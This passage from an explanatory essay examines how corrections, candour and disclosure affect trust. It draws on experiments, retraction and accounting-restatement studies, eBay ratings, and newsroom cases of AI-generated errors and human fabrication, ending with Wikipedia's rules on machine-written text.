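Only 19% of people who saw the retraction thought the claim accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the critic's question and 63% of those who saw neither post. Trust fell much less than belief in the claim did, and it fell most among people who trusted the media most. Retracting the story before the critic spoke made no measurable difference to trust.

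The figures make honesty look slightly worse than it is, because most people in the comparison group still believed the false story. The 0.11-point loss therefore includes the effect of learning that the CBC had been wrong, which would also have occurred if someone else had proved it. The critic's post is not a fair comparison because it only raised doubts. To test whether admitting an error is better than having it exposed, researchers would need a critic who establishes the error as clearly as the retraction does.

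A small loss of trust may also be justified. Someone who learns that an outlet published a false story about terrorism has reason to think the outlet a little less reliable. But it would be unfair for readers to trust it less than a rival that makes as many errors and never corrects them. This could easily happen, because readers hear about the first outlet's errors and not the rival's.

People say they value outlets that admit mistakes, but Freitag and colleagues cite only one earlier experiment on whether corrections raise trust. That experiment, in Sweden, tested a minor correction to the reported cost of a water park. Including the correction did not increase readers' trust in the news.

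Journalists can lose trust even by correcting other people's errors. In two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but lowered trust in the news and made the media seem more biased. The effect was strongest when the fact-check contradicted a falsehood that suited the reader's politics. Some of the trust lost after a correction may therefore come from annoyance at unwelcome news, which even the most candid outlet could not avoid causing.

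Members of the team that ran the CBC experiment argue in Nieman Lab that news organisations should accept a short-term loss of credibility to inform people. The experiment supports this if accurate beliefs matter most. It cannot show whether the loss is short-term, because it measured trust only once after the retraction.

### Stating uncertainty and drawbacks

An author can also be candid before any error, by saying how uncertain a claim is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text estimated that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third said only that the figure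 "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people recognise that the number was uncertain without significantly lowering their trust in it or in the writers. The vague statement lowered both. In a second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, vague wording again lowered trust in the number but did not significantly affect trust in the writers. Doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference, perhaps because participants had nothing to compare it with.

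Vague wording may do more harm because it leaves people to imagine how wrong the number could be. The range limits the error to about 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit. The vaguer version gave readers less information, so it was reasonable to trust it less.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) supports the finding about ranges with a larger experiment, which tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Adding a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A publisher of generated text might apply this by stating how many claims an editor checked and how many were wrong, instead of warning that the article "may contain errors". But the experiments tested only statistics, so readers might react differently to such a statement.

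Disclosing a drawback is harder because it may stop people from doing what the author recommends. Petersen, Bor and colleagues found in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* that openly discussing a vaccine's disadvantages made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

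This is a dilemma for a health authority during an epidemic, since lower acceptance can lead to deaths immediately, while trust may matter most in the next emergency. Leaving out the drawbacks is also risky. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and of these, 61% felt important information was missing. People who already doubt a vaccine may blame officials for a doubt they would have had anyway, so the survey is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

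### Why candour sometimes lowers trust

These results seem to conflict, since candour lowered trust in the CBC but raised it in the vaccine experiments. Readers learn from an admission both that something has gone wrong and that the source is willing to say so. The effect on trust depends on which matters more to them and on whether they already knew about the problem.

Suppose that learning about an error lowers a reader's trust by b, and seeing the source admit it raises trust by c. A reader who already knew about the error gains c from the admission. A reader who did not know changes by c − b. If a share k of readers already knew, the average change is

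c − (1 − k)·b,

which is positive when k > 1 − c ÷ b. With invented values of 6 points for b and 2 for c, an admission raises average trust only if more than two thirds of readers already know about the error. If everyone knows, the source has nothing to lose by admitting it. An editor who discovers an error that no reader has noticed is in the opposite position, and will lose trust by publishing a correction unless readers value candour more than they mind the error.

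The CBC experiment does not necessarily contradict this, even though the retraction lowered trust by another 0.08 points among people who had already read the critic's question. More than half of those who read only the question still believed the story, so for many people the retraction was the first convincing evidence of an error. Their loss of trust therefore does not show how they would have reacted if they had already been sure the story was wrong.

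*Softening the blow* (2014) is a better test of the value of candour because it compares companies that disclosed their own bad news with companies whose bad news came from someone else. Consumers learned of a problem either way, but self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for companies without a good reputation, apparently because it made them seem more trustworthy. It made no difference for companies with a good reputation, perhaps because consumers already expected them to be honest.

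The effect of candour also depends on who or what the bad news is about. Talking openly about a vaccine's side effects reflects badly on the vaccine but well on the health authority, so acceptance of the vaccine can fall while trust in the authority rises. Similarly, a range around an unemployment figure suggests that unemployment is hard to measure, not that the statisticians did poor work. A retraction is different because the outlet that gets credit for candour also made the error.

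Even so, admitting a flaw in one's own work does not always lower trust. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021), Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer found that members of the public considered researchers more trustworthy and credible when the researchers criticised their own work. People may expect scientists to revise their findings, and so lose less trust in a researcher over a flaw than in a newspaper over a false story.

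People also give less credit for candour that looks calculated. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) tested whether it helps organisations to announce a crisis before the media report it, and found that it did when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A publisher that advertises its honesty to attract subscribers may therefore benefit less from it than one that simply prints the correction.

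## Records of scientists, firms and sellers after a loss of reputation

Experiments on repairing trust follow people for minutes or weeks, which is too short to show whether a reputation ever recovers. Citation counts, share prices and sales records cover years, but they are harder to interpret because nobody assigns at random who confesses and who is exposed.

### Scientists with a retracted paper

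A journal that finds a paper unsound can retract it by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. The authors' other papers stay in print. Scientists rarely repeat an experiment before citing it, so citations to those papers roughly measure whether colleagues still trust the authors.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) used the Web of Science, a database of over 26 million articles, to study 667 retracted papers whose authors had no other retraction. They traced 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 of these authors and matched each with two others from the same field and year that had been cited at almost the same rate until the retraction. The matched papers show roughly how often the earlier papers would have been cited without the retraction.

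When authors had not reported the problem in a retracted paper themselves, citations to each of their earlier papers fell an average of 6.9% below those of matched papers. The gap was 4.7% in the first two years and 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported the error, their earlier papers showed no measurable loss. In the long run, the retracted paper itself lost 86% of its citations when the authors had reported the error and 82% when they had not.

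Authors who confessed to their errors avoided losing citations to their earlier work, but a selfish author still has little reason to confess. A retracted paper lost an average of 2.88 citations a year. Without a confession, the author's 26 or so earlier papers together lost another 2.36, bringing the total to 5.24. By the same rule as for disclosing AI use, confessing is in the author's interest only if the chance of exposure is above 2.88 ÷ 5.24, or 55%. The threshold may be lower for authors who look further ahead, because the loss on earlier work grows to 5.39 citations a year after five years. But journals retracted only about 14 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. Even if only 1% of papers contained an error serious enough to retract, an author who kept quiet would have less than a 2% chance of exposure.

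The penalty also grew over time, whereas the counting model predicts recovery as good papers accumulate. Part of the delay may arise because many papers that appear in the first two years were written before the news. Authors who leave science also stop citing and presenting their own work, which could lower its citations even if nobody thought less of it.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that citations to faculty members' earlier work fell by 10% on average after a retraction, compared with similar authors who had none. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) quotes the same average from earlier research and puts the drop at 20% in cases of misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues also found that eminent scientists lost more than ordinary ones after misconduct, but not after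 an honest mistake.

*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) seems to contradict this, because eminent coauthors in the study lost few citations after misconduct while their less eminent colleagues lost many. The two findings are compatible if readers blame the least known member of a team when they can't tell who was responsible. A famous scientist who was clearly responsible doesn't have that protection and has more reputation to lose.

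Citation counts give little information about authors who stop publishing. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) followed 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. The study also matched 2,743 of the 14,579 with authors who had similar careers but no retraction. Those with a retraction stopped publishing earlier, and the difference was larger when the retraction drew more attention online. Beginners and authors whose papers involved misconduct or plagiarism were especially likely to stop.

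Those who stayed kept and gained more collaborators than similar authors without a retraction, although the collaborators they kept were generally less senior and less productive. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions among highly cited authors* (2025) reports that 3.3% of the scientists with the most citations over their careers had at least one retraction. This doesn't show that retractions are harmless, because prolific authors have more papers that could be retracted. Among top-cited authors with many retractions, only a minority were still top-cited in the most recent year.

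Retraction notices can have these effects only if readers see them. Memon and colleagues found that about three quarters of retracted papers got no online attention in the six months before and after retraction. A 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, found that retractions and other warnings made no difference to how often people cited 172 papers by one nutrition researcher. Because the preprint covers only one researcher's papers and some of the notices stopped short of retraction, it doesn't refute Lu and colleagues' finding of large losses.

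Readers also need to know who reported the error. Matsubara (2025), in *A Personal Note on "Retraction Notes"*, asks journals to mark author-requested retractions in the title of the notice. Otherwise, a researcher who reported their own error can look much like one who plagiarised.

### Firms that misstated their accounts

A company that finds errors in its published accounts issues a restatement, a corrected version. Investors then have to decide whether to believe its next report, which makes their reaction an unusually direct measure of trust in a text. Economists calculate it as

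earnings response = percentage change in share price ÷ size of the earnings surprise,

with the surprise measured as a percentage of the share price. If profits beat expectations by 1% of the share price and the price rises 3%, the response is 3. A weaker response to the same news suggests that investors doubt the figures.

In *Is the decline in the information content of earnings following restatements temporary?*, Cheng, Chen and Lo compared "material" earnings restatements with others. According to Accounting Today's *Companies Lose Credibility for 3 Years after Material Earnings Restatements* (2014), 343 counted as material because the company mentioned fraud or irregularities, or because regulators or independent investigators had looked into the misstatement. Share prices fell by an average of 7.2% in the three days after companies announced these restatements.

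Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2015), in *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility*, studied only restatements caused by irregularities and grouped the companies by how long each had taken to find and announce the problem. Lenders charge more when they doubt a borrower's accounts, so loan interest is another measure of credibility. Georgia Tech (2019) summarises research on the interest margin that companies paid after deliberate misreporting.

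Professional investors may have been the slowest audience to return. Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, examined 87 companies that the US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before detection, these companies had fewer outside directors than a control group, and their chief executives were more likely to chair the board. Their audit committees (the directors who oversee the accounts) also met less often and included fewer financial experts. Three years after detection, the companies had matched the control group on outside directors, and their audit committees met more often than the control group's.

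| Audience | Event | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share investors (Cheng and colleagues) | Ordinary restatement | Weaker response to earnings for one quarter |
| Share investors (Cheng and colleagues) | Material restatement | Weaker response for nearly three years |
| Share investors (Hirschey and colleagues) | Irregularity announced promptly | Weaker response for six quarters |
| Share investors (Hirschey and colleagues) | Irregularity announced slowly | Weaker response for 11 quarters |
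| Lenders (Georgia Tech) | Deliberate misreporting | Interest margin 20–86% higher in the first eight years |
| Analysts and large institutions (Farber) | Accounting fraud | No increase in analysts' coverage or institutions' shareholdings |

Lenders have good reason to be slow to trust a borrower, because they earn a few per cent a year if the borrower's accounts are honest and can lose the whole loan if the accounts are false.

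Reform seems to have helped with some investors. The companies in Farber's sample that improved their governance had better share returns, even after Farber allowed for their profits. An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings*, found no loss of credibility among companies that changed how they oversaw their financial reporting. It also found a much faster average recovery, about four quarters. Cheng and colleagues think that earlier research missed the long decline because it used narrower samples and a weaker test of which restatements were serious.

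The advantage of prompt announcement is harder to interpret because the faster companies also tended to use large auditing firms, have independent boards, and replace their executives or auditor afterwards. Investors may have been rewarding good management, of which speed was one sign. Speed made no difference before 2002, when the United States tightened its rules on auditing and company boards. After that, investors responded more strongly to the earnings of the faster companies from the fourth to the twelfth quarter. Investors may give more weight to an early admission when outsiders are checking what the company does next.

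Companies can also try to repair their reputations more widely. Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014), in *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, found 1,765 such actions in press releases from 94 companies that had restated their accounts and from matched companies that had not. These actions were more frequent after a restatement, and they raised share prices more at the restating companies than at the matched ones. Cooley's *Post-Restatement Rebuilding Actions* puts the average gain at 2% for each of ten types of action. At that rate, a company would need four actions to undo a fall of 7.2%.

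The most common actions were cheap, such as charitable donations and longer warranties. Share repurchases and special dividends were the rarest and raised share prices most, by more than 3%. Spence's argument about costly signals would predict this, since a company that has invented its profits will struggle to pay out cash. But investors like receiving cash whether or not they trust the accounts, so a higher share price is only indirect evidence of trust. Actions aimed at both investors and other groups were associated with more credible earnings reports, which is more direct evidence.

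CFA Institute's *governance and performance changes after accusations of corporate fraud* found that companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001 added outside directors, and that their long-run share returns matched those of similar companies that had not been accused. But matching returns don't show that the companies recovered their initial losses. If a share falls from $100 to $80 and then grows as fast as its rivals, its returns after the fall look normal even though it has never made up the lost $20.

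### How one fraud affects trust in others

A scandal can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. Giannetti and Wang (2015) found that after a fraud came to light in an American state, households there held fewer shares in honest companies as well as fraudulent ones. Even households that had owned no shares in a fraudulent company reduced their shareholdings. This is pooling in a real market, and since the honest companies had no wrongdoing to confess, confession could hardly have prevented it.

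*Shaking the Faith?* (2024) compared stock markets around the world and found that after a scandal, fewer people invested in high-trust markets but more invested in low-trust ones, where investors also reacted more strongly to earnings news. The study suggests that investors in low-trust markets may have taken the scandal as a sign that somebody was now checking. If readers of generated text behave the same way, exposing a fake article would do the most damage to trust among people who had assumed that fakes weren't being published, and could reassure people who had assumed that nobody was looking for them.

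### Sellers on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay rate sellers after each sale, and anyone can see the ratings. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed sellers over time. A typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week until the first negative rating, then shrank by 8% a week. If these rates held for ten weeks after the rating, the seller would have about a quarter of the weekly sales that a clean record would have brought.

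Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales but arrived 25% faster. Sellers may take less care after a first negative rating because they have less reputation left to protect. Any penalty that falls mainly on the first offence risks making behaviour worse in this way. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller whom others have already criticised.

Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some had probably stopped trying because they planned to leave. The fall in sales after a first negative rating may also come partly from sellers losing interest rather than buyers losing trust. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) note that sellers who leave may return under a new identity, and that some sellers build good ratings cheaply by buying things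 before they start to sell.

### People who confess and people who disappear

Lu and colleagues' result on self-reporting is the best evidence from real careers that honesty protects a reputation, but it may reflect differences between the authors who confess and those who don't, rather than an effect of confessing. Suppose fraud always reduces citations to an author's earlier work by 10%, honest mistakes don't reduce them, and confessing makes no difference. If 5% of the authors who confess committed fraud, compared with 70% of the others, the average losses would be 0.5% and 7%, which is almost exactly the pattern in the data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent.

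A better test would compare honest mistakes that authors reported with equally serious honest mistakes that someone else found. Only 22% of the retractions in the database were self-reported, so this test would need many more cases. The laboratory experiments don't need such matching because they assign the apology or denial at random, but their participants have no careers at stake.

Success among people and firms that stay active can show that recovery from a loss of reputation is possible, but it overstates the chances of someone who has just lost theirs, because it leaves out those who quit. For example, 100 websites might publish false stories, after which readers' trust is 75% for half of them and 35% for the other half, an average of 55%. If the less trusted half close within a year, average trust among the remaining sites rises to 75%, even though no reader has changed their mind.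 The active scientists in Memon and colleagues' study are survivors in this sense, and so are the companies in the study of reputation repair, which left out bankruptcies.

### What anonymous writing lacks

Scientists and listed companies have stable identities and leave records that others can search. A chemist who changed their name would lose credit for every good paper along with the bad one, and a company can't easily hide its past from its auditor and its bank. An eBay seller also has a visible record, but can abandon the account more easily.

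Reform that requires sacrifice is easiest to see in companies, which can publicly appoint directors and submit to more audits. Some spend money on the people they harmed. According to *Hacking corporate reputations*, in the Review of Finance, companies raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker after data breaches that affected employees' records. A scientist who asks for a retraction gives up a publication, a smaller sacrifice but one that a careless author would still rather avoid.

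An anonymous article usually has none of these features. Even a sincere confession is then worth little, because the reader cannot connect it to a past record, check that a promised reform is real or watch what the author does next.

Writers can escape this position without giving their legal names. A blogger who has used one pseudonym for ten years, with every article and correction still online, has an identity that would be painful to abandon and a record that strangers can inspect. In that respect, the blogger is more like the chemist than like someone who publishes an unsigned page.

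## How publishers and Wikipedia responded to fabricated material

A well-known publisher that prints something false can't easily disappear, and its readers can see what it admits, how much it corrects and which rules it changes. It is much harder to find out whether they trust it again, because few people think to measure trust in an outlet before an unexpected scandal. Case histories therefore show more about how publishers try to repair trust than about whether they succeed.

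Known cases of fabrication are a skewed sample. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI failures for the trade magazine Press Gazette, and it includes only those that somebody noticed. Outlets whose invented quotations go unnoticed lose no trust, so a list of scandals makes concealment look riskier than it is. Luck often plays a part in detection. The Mississippi Free Press learned that one of its columnists was fake only when an invoice arrived under a different name.

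### CNET's finance articles

In November 2022, the American technology site CNET began publishing short explainers on personal finance, written by its own AI software, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". According to The Desk (2023), a media news site, readers had to hover over the byline to learn that software had written the articles. Few readers were likely to see this disclosure, because hardly anyone hovers over a byline and phones have no cursor. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, some people missed a notice at the top of an article even after being told to read it.

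The news site Futurism revealed in January 2023 that CNET was publishing AI-generated articles, and then found errors in them. One explainer said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. The correct figure is $300. CNET fixed this and other mistakes in the article and added a correction that was 167 words long, by Vice's count.

CNET then audited all 77 articles. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 needed corrections and that editors also changed some because of plagiarism. Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, said that only a small number needed substantial correction, while others had minor faults such as an incomplete company name. Because CNET's 53% correction rate includes these minor faults, it is not comparable with the 41% of AI-labelled newspaper articles in which Russell and colleagues found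 an invented or wrong claim.

The audit was most damaging to Guglielmo's claim that human editors rigorously checked every CNET article before publication. If they did, they missed something in more than half of the articles, including a mistake about interest that an attentive editor should have caught. An outsider showed that the review had failed. A publisher that asks readers to trust it because humans review its articles has to show that the review works.

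CNET made its admissions in stages, each after someone else's report. Guglielmo first told readers that CNET was "experimenting" and shortened the byline to "CNET Money", according to The Desk. The corrections and the audit followed, and CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports that CNET also paused the tool. Guglielmo told staff on a call, "We didn't do it in secret; we did it quietly," according to The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half*, which also reports that CNET's own writers had trouble telling which articles were generated. The Shortcut dates the use of AI to well before November 2022, when CNET said the finance articles began.

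There seems to be no survey of CNET's readers from before and after it published AI articles, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors, a demanding group of users, keep a public list rating how far Wikipedia articles can rely on each source. They treated CNET as generally reliable until the marketing company Red Ventures bought it in October 2020, and disagreed about its articles from the next two years. They rated everything from November 2022 onwards as generally unreliable. By Guglielmo's figures, the AI articles were about 1% of what CNET published that November, but the editors knowingly pooled the other 99% with them under the same rating.

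The change of owner had already hurt CNET's rating, so the AI articles don't explain the whole decline. CNET then adopted a stricter AI policy, which the marketing blog Cut the SaaS dates to June 2023, but the new rules alone did not quickly win these users back, and CNET still had the lowest rating in early 2024.

### Invented books and invented quotations

The Chicago Sun-Times printed a 64-page summer guide with a list of recommended books on Sunday, 18 May 2025. More than half of the recommended books do not exist, according to the headline of Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*. The list named real authors, crediting Isabel Allende with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* and Andy Weir with *The Last Algorithm*, but readers soon noticed that they had not written these books.

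A freelancer for King Features, a syndicate that sells ready-made pages to newspapers, had generated the Chicago Sun-Times summer reading list with AI and not checked it. "No excuses," he told 404 Media (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). According to Fortune (2025), King Features told reporters that he had not disclosed his use of AI, that its policy forbids such use, and that the Philadelphia Inquirer was the only other newspaper to use the guide. King Features had not checked his work, and nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, had reviewed the section. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes a Chicago Public Media vice president as saying that the company had never reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features.

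The newspaper's first statement, reproduced in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, emphasised that the newsroom had neither created nor approved the guide, though it also called the errors unacceptable. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, later said it was "equally unacceptable" that the newspaper had not told readers that the section came from outside. Subscribers would not have to pay for that edition. This response was better than the first because it admitted the newspaper's own mistake, whereas the errors about the books were the freelancer's. In the experiment on organisations' apologies, accepting responsibility repaired more trust than making excuses.

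"We are committed to making sure this never happens again," the newspaper added, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. To keep that promise, someone must read every insert before it goes to print, but a fifth of the newspaper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. The corrections also didn't reach everyone. A reference librarian told 404 Media that library users were still asking for the invented books that summer. They had evidently seen or heard about the list without learning that it was wrong.

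A March 2026 case involved a far more senior journalist and a fuller investigation. Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and then run the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the company's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and wrote a newsletter about the press. NRC examined his work and found fake quotations in 15 of 53 pieces (DutchNews, *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*, 2026). Seven of the people quoted said they had never made the statements (Stephens, *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes*, 2026).

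Vandermeersch had asked chatbots to summarise material and trusted the summaries. Mediahuis suspended him, and its chief executive said Vandermeersch had broken the company's strict rules on AI. According to Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends Peter Vandermeersch after former Irish boss admits misuse of AI*, several articles also disappeared from the Irish Independent's website. Vandermeersch confirmed that he had used AI and said he had also been wrong to leave NRC to correct the quotations instead of doing it himself at once.

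The episode reflects better on NRC than on Mediahuis. NRC's reporters exposed a man who had led their newspaper for years and embarrassed their employer, which a newspaper with low standards would be unlikely to do. Knowing that 15 out of 53 pieces contained fake quotations also gives readers some idea of the extent of the problem, whereas the Sun-Times' readers learned about one list and could only guess about other inserts from the same supplier.

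Berlingske, a Danish newspaper, went further and hired an outside consultant. In May 2026 it had sent a journalist home because an article about drinking water contained invented quotations, passages and people. The consultant reviewed everything else the journalist had written since January. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the consultant found no further errors of that kind, only small ones, unrelated to AI, in four articles. Berlingske said it would correct those, apologised a second time and let the journalist return. Readers still have to trust the newspaper's account, since Berlingske hired the consultant and announced the result itself. But the review gives them a reason to believe the journalist's other work, which an apology alone would not.

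Some German newspapers chose to take articles down. In June 2026 Berlin's Tagesspiegel stopped running columns by Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former editor-in-chief, after it emerged that he had used AI to compose opinion pieces. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) quotes his apology, in which he said he should have made the use of AI clear. The newspaper took several of the texts offline while it examined them. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung also removed a guest article by Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia. Deleting an article prevents it from misleading more people, but readers can then no longer judge how bad it was. Scientific journals handle this better, because they usually keep a retracted paper available with a warning attached.

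The media researcher Vera Katzenberger told DW she thinks the Tagesspiegel case shook trust but also showed that newsrooms take their rules seriously. "Trust is not built and lost on one single incident," she said. Her comment fits the view that trust changes gradually, but it is an expert's opinion, and nobody polled the Tagesspiegel's readers.

The facts are harder to establish when a writer does not admit to using AI. In late November 2026, readers ran a *New York Times* opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert through the AI detector Pangram, which classified more than 70% of it as AI-generated. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result, and higher percentages for several of Alpert's recent articles elsewhere. Alpert denies using AI for any of them and says that the essay went through several rounds of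 revision with the newspaper's editors. Pangram almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated in tests by Desai and colleagues, but readers still have to weigh its score against Alpert's denial. In such cases, editors have no established error to apologise for, and an author who did not use AI has no obvious way to prove it.

### Der Spiegel after Claas Relotius

People fabricated articles before language models existed. On 19 December 2018, the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* announced that its prize-winning reporter Claas Relotius had been inventing scenes, interviews and people for years. Relotius had contributed to almost 60 articles since 2011, according to Arab News, and at first admitted that at least 14 were partly made up. But Fehrle, who sat on the commission that investigated the case, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of his texts turned out to be incorrect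 or completely falsified.

Neither Relotius's editors nor *Der Spiegel*'s large fact-checking department caught his fabrications. Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter whom the magazine had paired with Relotius against his will, doubted a story about a vigilante group on the Mexican border and looked up the places and people in it on his own initiative. For several weeks his superiors didn't believe him, because they suspected he was jealous of a more talented colleague, but the magazine eventually admitted the fraud openly.

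The magazine's fact-checkers had passed all sixty false articles, which gives readers reason to wonder about articles by its other writers too. That doubt makes the scandal more serious, even though sixty articles are a tiny part of what a weekly magazine publishes in seven years.

Once convinced, the magazine broke the story itself. It published a long account on its website and, that Saturday, a 23-page special report, according to The Daily Tribune's *Spiegel apologises in cover story on faked news scandal*. The American ambassador asked for an independent investigation because many of the fabrications were about life in the United States. *Der Spiegel* appointed a commission that was only partly independent. Fehrle came from outside, but the other two members were the magazine's new head of news and Clemens Höges, who had worked there for many years. In 2019 Columbia Journalism Review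 reported that Höges would not say when the commission's report would appear or whether the public would see all of it. The magazine published the report that May.

According to Fehrle, the commission first had to check every text and then, which was harder, explain why nobody had noticed Relotius's fabrications. She blames a cult of the beautifully composed feature story, research that nobody else could verify, and a department in which reporters took checking as an insult. None of these problems is unique to *Der Spiegel*. Relotius had also placed fabricated stories with other outlets, so rival editors had to ask the same questions.

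The magazine then adopted stricter rules. Reporters have to document their research more fully and in a form that others can verify, and articles should make it clearer to readers how they were produced. An ombuds office follows up tips about doubtful articles, so that a reporter who suspects a colleague, as Moreno did, doesn't have to convince that colleague's boss. Its three members all work for the magazine, as head of the legal department, fact-checker and head of news. Fehrle concedes that a pessimist might say the rules have only made faking harder. That would still be worth something, because a rule can make fraud rarer without making it impossible. But readers can't see the research files, so most of the improvement is invisible to them.

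Three years after the scandal, Fehrle wrote that it had not led to a lasting loss of credibility. She gives no circulation figures or polls to support this, and as a member of the commission she had an interest in a good outcome. The reforms are much better documented than their effect on readers.

Fehrle attributes the recovery partly to luck. Steffen Klusmann, the incoming editor-in-chief, had joined *Der Spiegel* but not yet taken office, so he could be open about his predecessors' failure without confessing one of his own. If she is right, the magazine's candour is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because most editors who discover a fabrication published it themselves and so have a stronger reason to keep quiet.

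Testing her claim would take surveys from before and after, for *Der Spiegel* and for similar outlets. The effect of the scandal would then be

effect = (*Spiegel* after − *Spiegel* before) − (rivals after − rivals before).

In an invented example, trust in *Der Spiegel* falls from 70% to 64% while trust in its rivals falls from 68% to 66%, so the scandal would account for a loss of four points. Surveys of 2,000 people each could barely detect this, because the margin of error on the difference would also be about four points if people's answers about different outlets were unrelated. Subtracting the rivals' decline would also understate the damage if the scandal had lowered trust in them too, which is quite likely because Relotius had written for some of them. Researchers can't randomly choose which readers are exposed to a fraud, as they could choose which quiz each of the *Süddeutsche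 Zeitung*'s readers took.

Sales figures would be easier to obtain but harder to interpret, because print magazines were already losing buyers and a subscriber may keep paying out of habit while believing less of what the magazine prints.

### How Wikipedia became credible

Unlike *Der Spiegel*, Wikipedia began with a poor reputation and improved it. Anyone could edit the encyclopedia, usually without giving a name. In 2005 the American journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that for about four months his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Wikipedia responded by preventing unregistered visitors from creating articles in the English edition.

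Wikipedia's reputation may already have been worse than its accuracy deserved. In December 2005, *Nature* published a comparison in which experts reviewed 42 pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four mistakes per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*. *Britannica*'s publisher rejected the comparison as badly flawed. Critics kept questioning Wikipedia's reliability through the 2000s, but by the late 2010s the English edition was generally praised.

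Wikipedia's core content policies, which Information Age summarises, require articles to be objective, to rest on reliable third-party sources that readers can verify, and to contain no original research. The site does not vouch for its authors, but a reader who doubts a sentence can check its source. Wikipedia also keeps every earlier version of an article in a public history, where anyone can see what changed and undo it. Since 2007, automatic programs have helped volunteers find and remove vandalism.

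Wikipedia editors build up records too, even under invented names. Barkeep49, an influential editor who prefers not to reveal his real name, has a public list of edits. His record is much like that of a long-standing pseudonymous blogger, except that Wikipedia keeps it and he can't quietly delete it.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules probably deserve a good deal of the credit for the improvement in trust, but people also grew up with Wikipedia, search engines put it at the top of their results, and it was free. When people consult a source every day without obvious harm, their trust in it grows with use, whatever its policies. We can't separate the effect of the rules from these other causes because there is no version of Wikipedia without them to compare.

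### Wikipedia's rules on generated text

Wikipedia has accepted machine-written text for most of its existence. In 2002 a program called rambot used census data to write short articles, starting the vast majority of the site's entries on American towns, cities and counties. Its sentences followed directly from a public table, and a person was responsible for the program. Language models can produce a sentence with no source, or with a source that doesn't support it, which breaks the sourcing rule that readers' confidence depends on.

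Volunteers tightened the rules on the English-language site over about a year. In 2023 they had considered a ban too harsh.

| Date | Change on English-language Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Editors may nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion |
| 24 November 2025 | Guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch |
| 5 December 2025 | Automatic filter for possible AI-generated text |
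| 20 March 2026 | Guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite any article content |
| 16 September 2026 | Automatic filter for citations that may come from AI |
| 24 September 2026 | Warning when someone pastes text containing a chatbot's hidden data |

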